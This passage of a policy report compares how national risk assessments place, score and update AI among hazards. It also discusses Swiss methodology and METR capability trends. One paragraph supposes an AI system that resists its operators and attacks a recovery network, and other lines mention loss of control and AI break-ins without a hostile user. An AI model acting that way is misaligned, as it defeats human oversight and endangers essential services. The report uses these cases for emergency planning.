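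Despite this experience, they still set the worst case too low. According to Boyd and Wilson, Kohler found that COVID-19 exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most national assessments, although it killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact classes that roughly matched it. Boyd and Wilson estimate that COVID-19 accounts for 95% of this century's disaster deaths, even by the official count. Planners who prepare only for the most typical disaster may therefore miss the one that causes most of the harm.

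Listing a danger does not guarantee good preparation either. The Dutch network had written a pandemic scenario before COVID-19, and the national safety board discussed that scenario at length when it later investigated the country's response. A catastrophic AI scenario could likewise be in a report for years without any ministry changing its plans.

Nuclear war is more comparable to loss of control over AI, because there has never been a large one and a small country could do little to prevent it. Finland lists a military attack and New Zealand an armed conflict, but it is unclear whether either government has assessed a nuclear war between other countries. Boyd and Wilson tried Switzerland's risk assessment method in a workshop on how such a war would affect a country that took no part in it, and found the highest impact classes seriously inadequate.

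A country far from the fighting could still prepare for a nuclear war by working out how to grow food in a colder climate, ration fuel and keep essential services running without imports. It could do this without knowing which government would fire first. Much the same plans would help after a giant volcanic eruption, and similar preparations would help after an AI accident abroad that cut off trade, payments or communications.

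These preparations would help less against an AI system that interfered with the recovery. An AI system that resisted its operators might attack the backup network as soon as engineers switched it on, whereas soot from a nuclear war does not respond when farmers change their crops. Planners would need people who could isolate infected computers and restart essential services from clean copies. This could be rehearsed without first agreeing on how likely such a system is.

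## What explains the differences between countries?

The table compares the main documents. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Germany are missing because it is unclear how their national risk assessments treat AI.

| Country | Document | Date | How AI appears | AI scored? | Catastrophic AI scenario? | Secret or unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | National risk analysis | Early 2026 | Not among the hazards added since 2020; otherwise unclear | None known | None known | Individual experts' estimates |
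| Netherlands | National risk assessment | 2022 | Inside a disinformation scenario; AI-driven hacking as a latent threat | Only within that scenario | None known | Preparations for geopolitical incidents |
| Finland | National risk assessment | November 2026 | Driver of cyberattacks, possibly more | Unclear | None known | At least part of the infrastructure assessment |
| Estonia | National risk assessment | Undated | Not among the general trends; otherwise unclear | Unclear | None known | Details behind the public summaries |
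| Ireland | Prime minister's overview | September 2024 | Own entry, together with other advanced technologies | No | None known | Nothing known |
| Ireland | Defence department's assessment | March 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | None known | Nothing known |
| Belgium | National risk assessment | Latest edition | Emerging risk, treated as a driver | Probably not | None known | Unclear |
| Australia | Crisis framework, without a ranking | September 2025 | Missing from the list of hazards | No | No | Any ranking that exists |
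| New Zealand | Public list of national risks | After May 2024 | Named inside "technological disruption" | Not publicly | Unknown | All detailed risk profiles |
| Canada | National Risk Profile | May 2023 | Missing | No | No | Second round, if finished |
| Canada | Foresight survey | 2024 | Own entry, sixth of 35 | Yes, by survey | No | Average scores |
| Singapore | National Security Risk Register | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The whole register |

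None of these governments is known to have given AI both its own entry and a score in a national risk assessment. Only Canada's foresight centre has published both, and its ranking is based on a survey, not government policy.

### Reasons that governments give

Few governments have explained how they decided where to place AI in their risk assessments. The Swiss government came close in December 2025, when it answered a request from Gerhard Andrey, a member of parliament. The Federal Council's *Report on the influence of artificial intelligence in cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that AI is a catalyst for existing trends in cybersecurity but does not change the fundamentals.

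This is a clear argument for treating AI as a driver, although the ministers were writing about cybersecurity, not the national risk analysis. It works well for phishing or malicious code, where the familiar defences still help, but less well for the AI break-ins of 2026, which involved no hostile user.

Other governments have given different reasons. The Irish defence department waits to assess an emerging risk until the risk suits its usual method. The Dutch security services see the threat as coming from AI's users. Belgium's crisis centre thinks AI is not yet well studied or dangerous.

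Swiss officials also explained why the 2026 edition of their national risk analysis no longer includes a related hazard, the failure of a data centre. According to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), it was no longer as critical as it had been five years earlier. Nine months later, Finnish officials raised the threat of terrorism against data centres. The scenarios differ, since one is an outage and the other an attack, and Swiss services may have better backups. But both offices were judging how much their country depends on computers, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions in the same year.

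### The office in charge

A prime minister's office might be more likely than a civil protection agency to name AI, because the office considers risks to the whole of society and does not have to send out emergency responders. Ireland fits this explanation best. The Taoiseach's department gave AI its own entry in 2024, while the Department of Defence, which plans for emergencies, is not known to have done so. New Zealand also fits, since its prime minister's department names AI in the public list of risks.

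Estonia does not fit the pattern, because its Government Office compiles the assessment at the centre of government but does not include AI among the general trends. Australia's crisis framework also comes from the prime minister's department and has no AI hazard. In Belgium, by contrast, a crisis centre does name AI.

The office in charge seems to have more influence on which dangers from AI officials consider. Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz) starts from its *Katalog der Gefährdungen* (2023), a catalogue of more than 100 hazards. A hazard qualifies if it has already happened somewhere or could happen within ten years, and if it would seriously harm the Swiss population. It must also be relevant to civil protection or critical infrastructure, and be able to grow from an everyday event into a national disaster.

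A faulty AI system that spread from one hospital to hundreds could meet all these conditions. The gradual loss of office jobs, the reason AI first appeared in the Irish overview, would probably not meet them because rescue services and infrastructure operators could do little about it.

Security services also tend to focus on dangers within their own field. Norway's security authority and Australia's ASIO concentrate on hostile people and states. But the Dutch services also wrote about the accidental failure of vital processes and, briefly, about loss of control, so a security service can look beyond attackers when asked to study AI as a whole.

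### What the method can score

Emergency planners may leave AI unscored because their methods suit sudden events with a known history. This explanation fits Canada's assessment, in which experts used past losses to set the size of the scenarios, and Finland's 2023 edition, which focuses on sudden incidents.

Switzerland fits this explanation less well. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis* (2026) ranks pandemics and electricity shortages as the greatest risks among 44 hazards, with drought also in the top five. Its method can count damage over decades, as with the spread of invasive species, so it does not exclude a danger just for being slow.

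Even so, none of the three hazards the office added in this edition concerns AI. The Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz's *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026) lists them as heavy rain with surface runoff, rockfall and a shortage of natural gas. For the other 41 hazards, the office revised what it had written for earlier editions.

The Swiss method could show AI's effect on attacks quite well. For deliberate harm, experts use intelligence and past events to rate the attackers' intent and ability from 1 to 5. They also rate the attack's feasibility, considering technical difficulty, organisation, staff and money. The average of the two ratings is the plausibility index. Suppose a chemical weapon attack gets 2 for both. If AI supplied the missing knowledge and raised feasibility to 4, the index would rise from 2 to 3, moving the attack from "somewhat plausible" to "quite plausible".

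Harm that an AI system causes by itself is harder to rate. There is no human attacker whose intent experts could rate, so they would presumably have to estimate how often such an event occurs. The lowest Swiss frequency class is for events expected less than once in 30,000 years, which the office describes as "only isolated, if any, known events worldwide". An unprecedented AI disaster would match that description. But the technology is only a few years old, so the lack of a precedent doesn't show that a disaster is that unlikely. Even if the chance of one were 20% a year, four years would pass without a disaster about 41% of the time.

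The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's treatment of extreme events matters even more for a catastrophic AI scenario. For each hazard, experts outline a significant, a major and an extreme scenario, but score only the major one. The office justifies this by arguing that rare events with very high damage can strongly influence priorities "without offering any concrete benefits for contingency planning". It also acknowledges that a hazard's total risk may differ from the risk of the scenario that experts score.

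Invented figures for AI accidents show how large that difference could be.

| Scenario | Damage | Expected once in | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | CHF 100 million | 5 years | CHF 20 million |
| Major (the one scored) | CHF 5 billion | 500 years | CHF 10 million |
| Extreme | CHF 1,000 billion | 5,000 years | CHF 200 million |

In this example, the Swiss diagram would show CHF 10 million of an average CHF 230 million a year, or about 4%. Leaving out extreme scenarios would omit much less for a hazard whose worst case is only slightly worse than its major scenario. AI may be among the hazards this rule affects most.

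The Swiss office knows about the academic criticism of this approach, since its risk report cites Boyd and Wilson, who want governments to include the largest risks. It is unclear whether its officials considered changing the rule.

Differences in method explain one pattern in the comparison, because naming a risk is much easier than agreeing on a scenario for it. Ireland and Belgium name AI in lists that do not require a score, and New Zealand names it in a public list without one.

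### The age of the scores

Documents written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would probably cover AI less than later ones. Canada and Ireland fit this pattern. Participants discussed Canada's scenarios in spring 2021, and in Ireland, AI appeared in the heading only in 2024.

The release of ChatGPT does not fully explain the differences between countries. Dutch analysts had covered AI by early 2022, before the release, and Irish officials had done so several years earlier. The Swiss analysis came out more than three years after the release but added no new AI hazard.

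The publication date can also make an assessment look newer than it is. The Swiss office launched its assessment at the end of 2022, published the hazard catalogue in 2023 and worked on the scenarios until 2025. If a hazard's circumstances had not changed and the responsible department still agreed with the old scores, the office kept them, adjusting them to the new method and checking them with specialists. Some scores published in 2026 may therefore rest on judgements from 2020.

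The next Swiss edition is planned for 2030, and AI could change before then. METR measures the pace of AI progress by the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

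An independent reanalysis supports METR's estimate of the doubling time. METR treats the time people need for each task as a known quantity, although it sometimes comes from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

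The next table shows how much longer the tasks would become between editions if the trend continued.

| Time between updates | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length | Growth if the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | South Korea's reviews of new hazards | 1.7 | 3 times | 2.9 to 3.6 times |
| 1 year | Australia's review of its crisis framework | 3.3 | 10 times | 8 to 13 times |
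| 3 years | Belgium; the Irish defence department | 10 | 1,000 times | 550 to 2,200 times |
| 5 years | Switzerland | 16.7 | 100,000 times | 36,000 to 380,000 times |

The five-year figure is not a forecast, because the trend behind it has lasted for only a year or two and may slow down long before 2030. Even if AI could complete tasks 1,000 times as long, attacks would not necessarily become 1,000 times as likely. METR also tests mostly software work, so its results are more relevant to hacking than to medical accidents. Still, the growth would be enormous even if the trend lasted for only half of the Swiss cycle. The Federal Office for Civil Protection expects its results to remain relevant for five to ten years, which is reasonable for earthquakes but hard to defend for cyberattacks.

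More frequent updates would help only if officials used them to reconsider AI. Australia's yearly reviews, for example, have not added an AI hazard.

European rules already require updates between the regular three-yearly ones "whenever there are important changes", as Pursiainen and Rød note. A government could use that clause to rescore its cyberattack scenarios after a jump in what AI can do, without reassessing floods and earthquakes. It is unclear whether any government has done this.

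### The experts in the room

Specialists usually judge the risks they know best, so an assessment with few AI specialists might neglect AI. Of the 265 experts who contributed to the Swiss assessment, 180 came from the public sector, 68 from business and associations, and 17 from academia. Each workshop had between six and 25 participants. If academics were spread evenly, a workshop of 25 would have one or two of them, and a workshop of six would often have none.

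Switzerland fits the explanation only loosely, because the officials who chose the hazards could get new ideas from several sources. AI specialists also work in government and business, and 41 of the experts came from companies that run critical infrastructure. The office drew on trend research from the Center for Security Studies in Zurich and on risk reports by the insurer Swiss Re and the World Economic Forum.

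Canada also partly fits this explanation. Specialists in disasters and emergency management worked on scenarios that did not include AI, while the foresight survey drew on a broader group. But the two groups also answered different questions. Nobody asked the disaster specialists to rate AI, and they might have rated it as high as the survey group did.

The Netherlands and Ireland count against the idea that technical expertise explains the differences. The Dutch network includes research institutes and intelligence services with plenty of technical knowledge, but it did not write an AI scenario in 2022. Irish civil servants gave AI its own entry after consulting the public, without needing a panel of AI researchers.

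How organisers combine opinions may matter as much as whom they invite. In Swiss workshops, experts write down their estimates separately, explain them to each other and can then revise them. If they still disagree, the organisers use an average or the median.

Suppose that eleven experts expect an AI disaster once in 10,000 years, while one expects it once in 30 years. The median is 10,000 years, and the average of the twelve answers is about 9,200 years, so with either method, including a very worried AI researcher would barely change the published figure. But if the organisers convert the answers into yearly chances before averaging them, the result is about once in 350 years, two classes higher on the Swiss scale.

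### Secrecy

Governments that keep their assessments secret may have considered AI much more thoroughly than outsiders can see. Singapore and New Zealand could fit this explanation, but the documents needed to check are not public.

Secrecy does not explain why Canada's assessment leaves out AI, because Canada published its scenarios, scales and scores. The Dutch and Swiss governments also publish a great deal, so secrecy cannot be the main reason their public assessments have no known AI scenario.

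Governments probably keep more about AI-assisted attacks secret than about AI accidents. In Switzerland, only the intelligence service rates the intelligence behind most of the attack scenarios, and the public sees only the combined result. The European exemption for security information also applies more obviously to a planned attack than to a hospital accident. Secret files may therefore contain more about AI-assisted terrorism or sabotage than the public versions do. There is less reason to expect hidden work on accidents, though a government might also be reluctant to reveal how much its power grid depends on one supplier.

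### Neighbours, companies and recent disasters

Having a hostile neighbour doesn't fully explain why some officials see AI mainly as a weapon. Finnish, Dutch and Australian officials all describe AI mainly as a driver of hostile acts, but only Finland borders Russia. Estonia also borders Russia, yet it doesn't include AI in its general trends.

None of the countries in the table is home to a developer of the most advanced AI models, so the absence of such companies cannot explain why the countries differ. It might explain why none of them has a known score for a catastrophic AI scenario, because officials may see an accident in a foreign laboratory as another country's responsibility.

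The Swiss catalogue gives some reason to doubt this. It includes volcanic eruptions abroad and fighting near the Swiss border, so officials do consider foreign events when they can imagine the effects at home.

Recent disasters seem to have more influence. The Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz chose all three of its new scenarios because of events in the preceding years. South Korea's centre for new hazards and Australia's recommendations on AI incidents also followed particular events.

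Ireland included AI in its risk assessment without a major AI accident happening first, so a disaster is not necessary. The Swiss rules also allow hazards that have never caused a disaster in the country, such as an attack with a radiological bomb. Even so, officials can more easily justify months of work on an event that everyone remembers. Countries could therefore wait for a serious AI accident before assessing the risk, and could then write a scenario that resembles that accident too closely.

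### Borrowed methods

Assessments may also be similar because countries copy each other's methods. Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection built its method on two earlier Swiss studies and on work from Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. For attacks, it adapted an indicator-based approach that it says the United Kingdom and Singapore also use.

European institutions have encouraged such borrowing for years. In 2009, the European Commission complained that national methods were too diverse to show which risks the Union faced as a whole. The next year it issued non-binding guidelines based on ISO 31000, and in 2019 its research centre added 162 pages of recommendations. Pursiainen and Rød found that some countries still concentrated on well-known natural hazards and paid limited attention to new threats.

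Governments seem to copy scales and procedures more readily than lists of risks, but they adapt even the scales. Dutch experts estimate the chance of an event within five years, while Swiss experts estimate how many years pass between such events. It is unclear whether any country has put AI on its list, or left it out, because another one did. Pursiainen and Rød studied methods in general, before AI was a common concern.

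Borrowing procedures also weakens the evidence from comparing countries, because their decisions may not be independent. If Switzerland and the Netherlands both lack a known AI scenario and use procedures with a common origin, the same feature of those procedures may have made AI hard to include in both countries.

### Which explanations can be told apart?

The table covers ten countries, but six explanations that may or may not apply to each country can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example. Ireland's overview, for instance, differs from Finland's assessment in its author, purpose, method, intended cycle and geography, and any of these differences could explain why Ireland has an AI entry.

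Two documents from the same country make a better comparison, because the country's neighbours and industry stay the same. Ireland and Canada each have a broad document, meant to widen debate, that names AI. Each also has a narrower document, meant to prepare for disasters, that omits AI or is not known to mention it. This supports the explanation based on method, if method includes a document's purpose. But these are only two pairs, and the Irish one depends partly on a document whose treatment of AI is unclear.

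In Ireland, the Taoiseach's department is responsible for a list of risks without scores and the defence department for a risk matrix, so it is unclear whether the office or the method matters more to AI's ranking. Canada's documents similarly differ in both purpose and choice of experts, so their effects can't be separated either.

An assessment's date has a clearer but smaller effect. In Ireland, new technology changed what officials wrote about AI sooner than it changed the heading they put it under. Secrecy limits what outsiders can find out, but there is little evidence that it determines what officials think. Having a hostile neighbour is the weakest explanation the comparison can test, because countries without one have put AI in much the same place.

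### Do governments that list AI take it more seriously?

The comparison shows little sign that governments that give AI its own entry also do more about it, which makes having an entry less meaningful. Ireland's overview, for example, assigns no department responsibility for the risk, and the OECD found no documented performance indicators in Ireland for checking whether departments carry out recommendations from the risk assessments.

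Governments whose risk assessments have no entry for AI have taken more concrete steps, such as Australia's proposal for an AI safety regulator and the Dutch rules on losing a supplier. Swiss ministers decided to identify AI projects more clearly in their national cyber strategy.

An entry can still be useful. Ireland may have taken steps that are not linked to its overview, and the other governments may have acted because of particular incidents or laws. An official who wants money for an AI exercise can also cite an entry to support the request.

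How a government follows up on a risk may show how seriously it takes that risk better than whether the risk has its own heading in the assessment. South Korean officials write to agencies every six months about the hazards they have identified. The agencies don't have to comply, but according to the OECD, the letters have contributed to some changes in regulation. Similar letters about AI would at least make it clear which agencies had done nothing.

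Ireland's defence officials are due to complete their next assessment in 2026 under the three-year cycle, which will provide a more direct test. If they add an AI scenario and assign a department to prepare for it, the 2024 entry may have influenced emergency planning. If they leave AI out again, lack of time is unlikely to be the reason, because they will have had two years to consider it.
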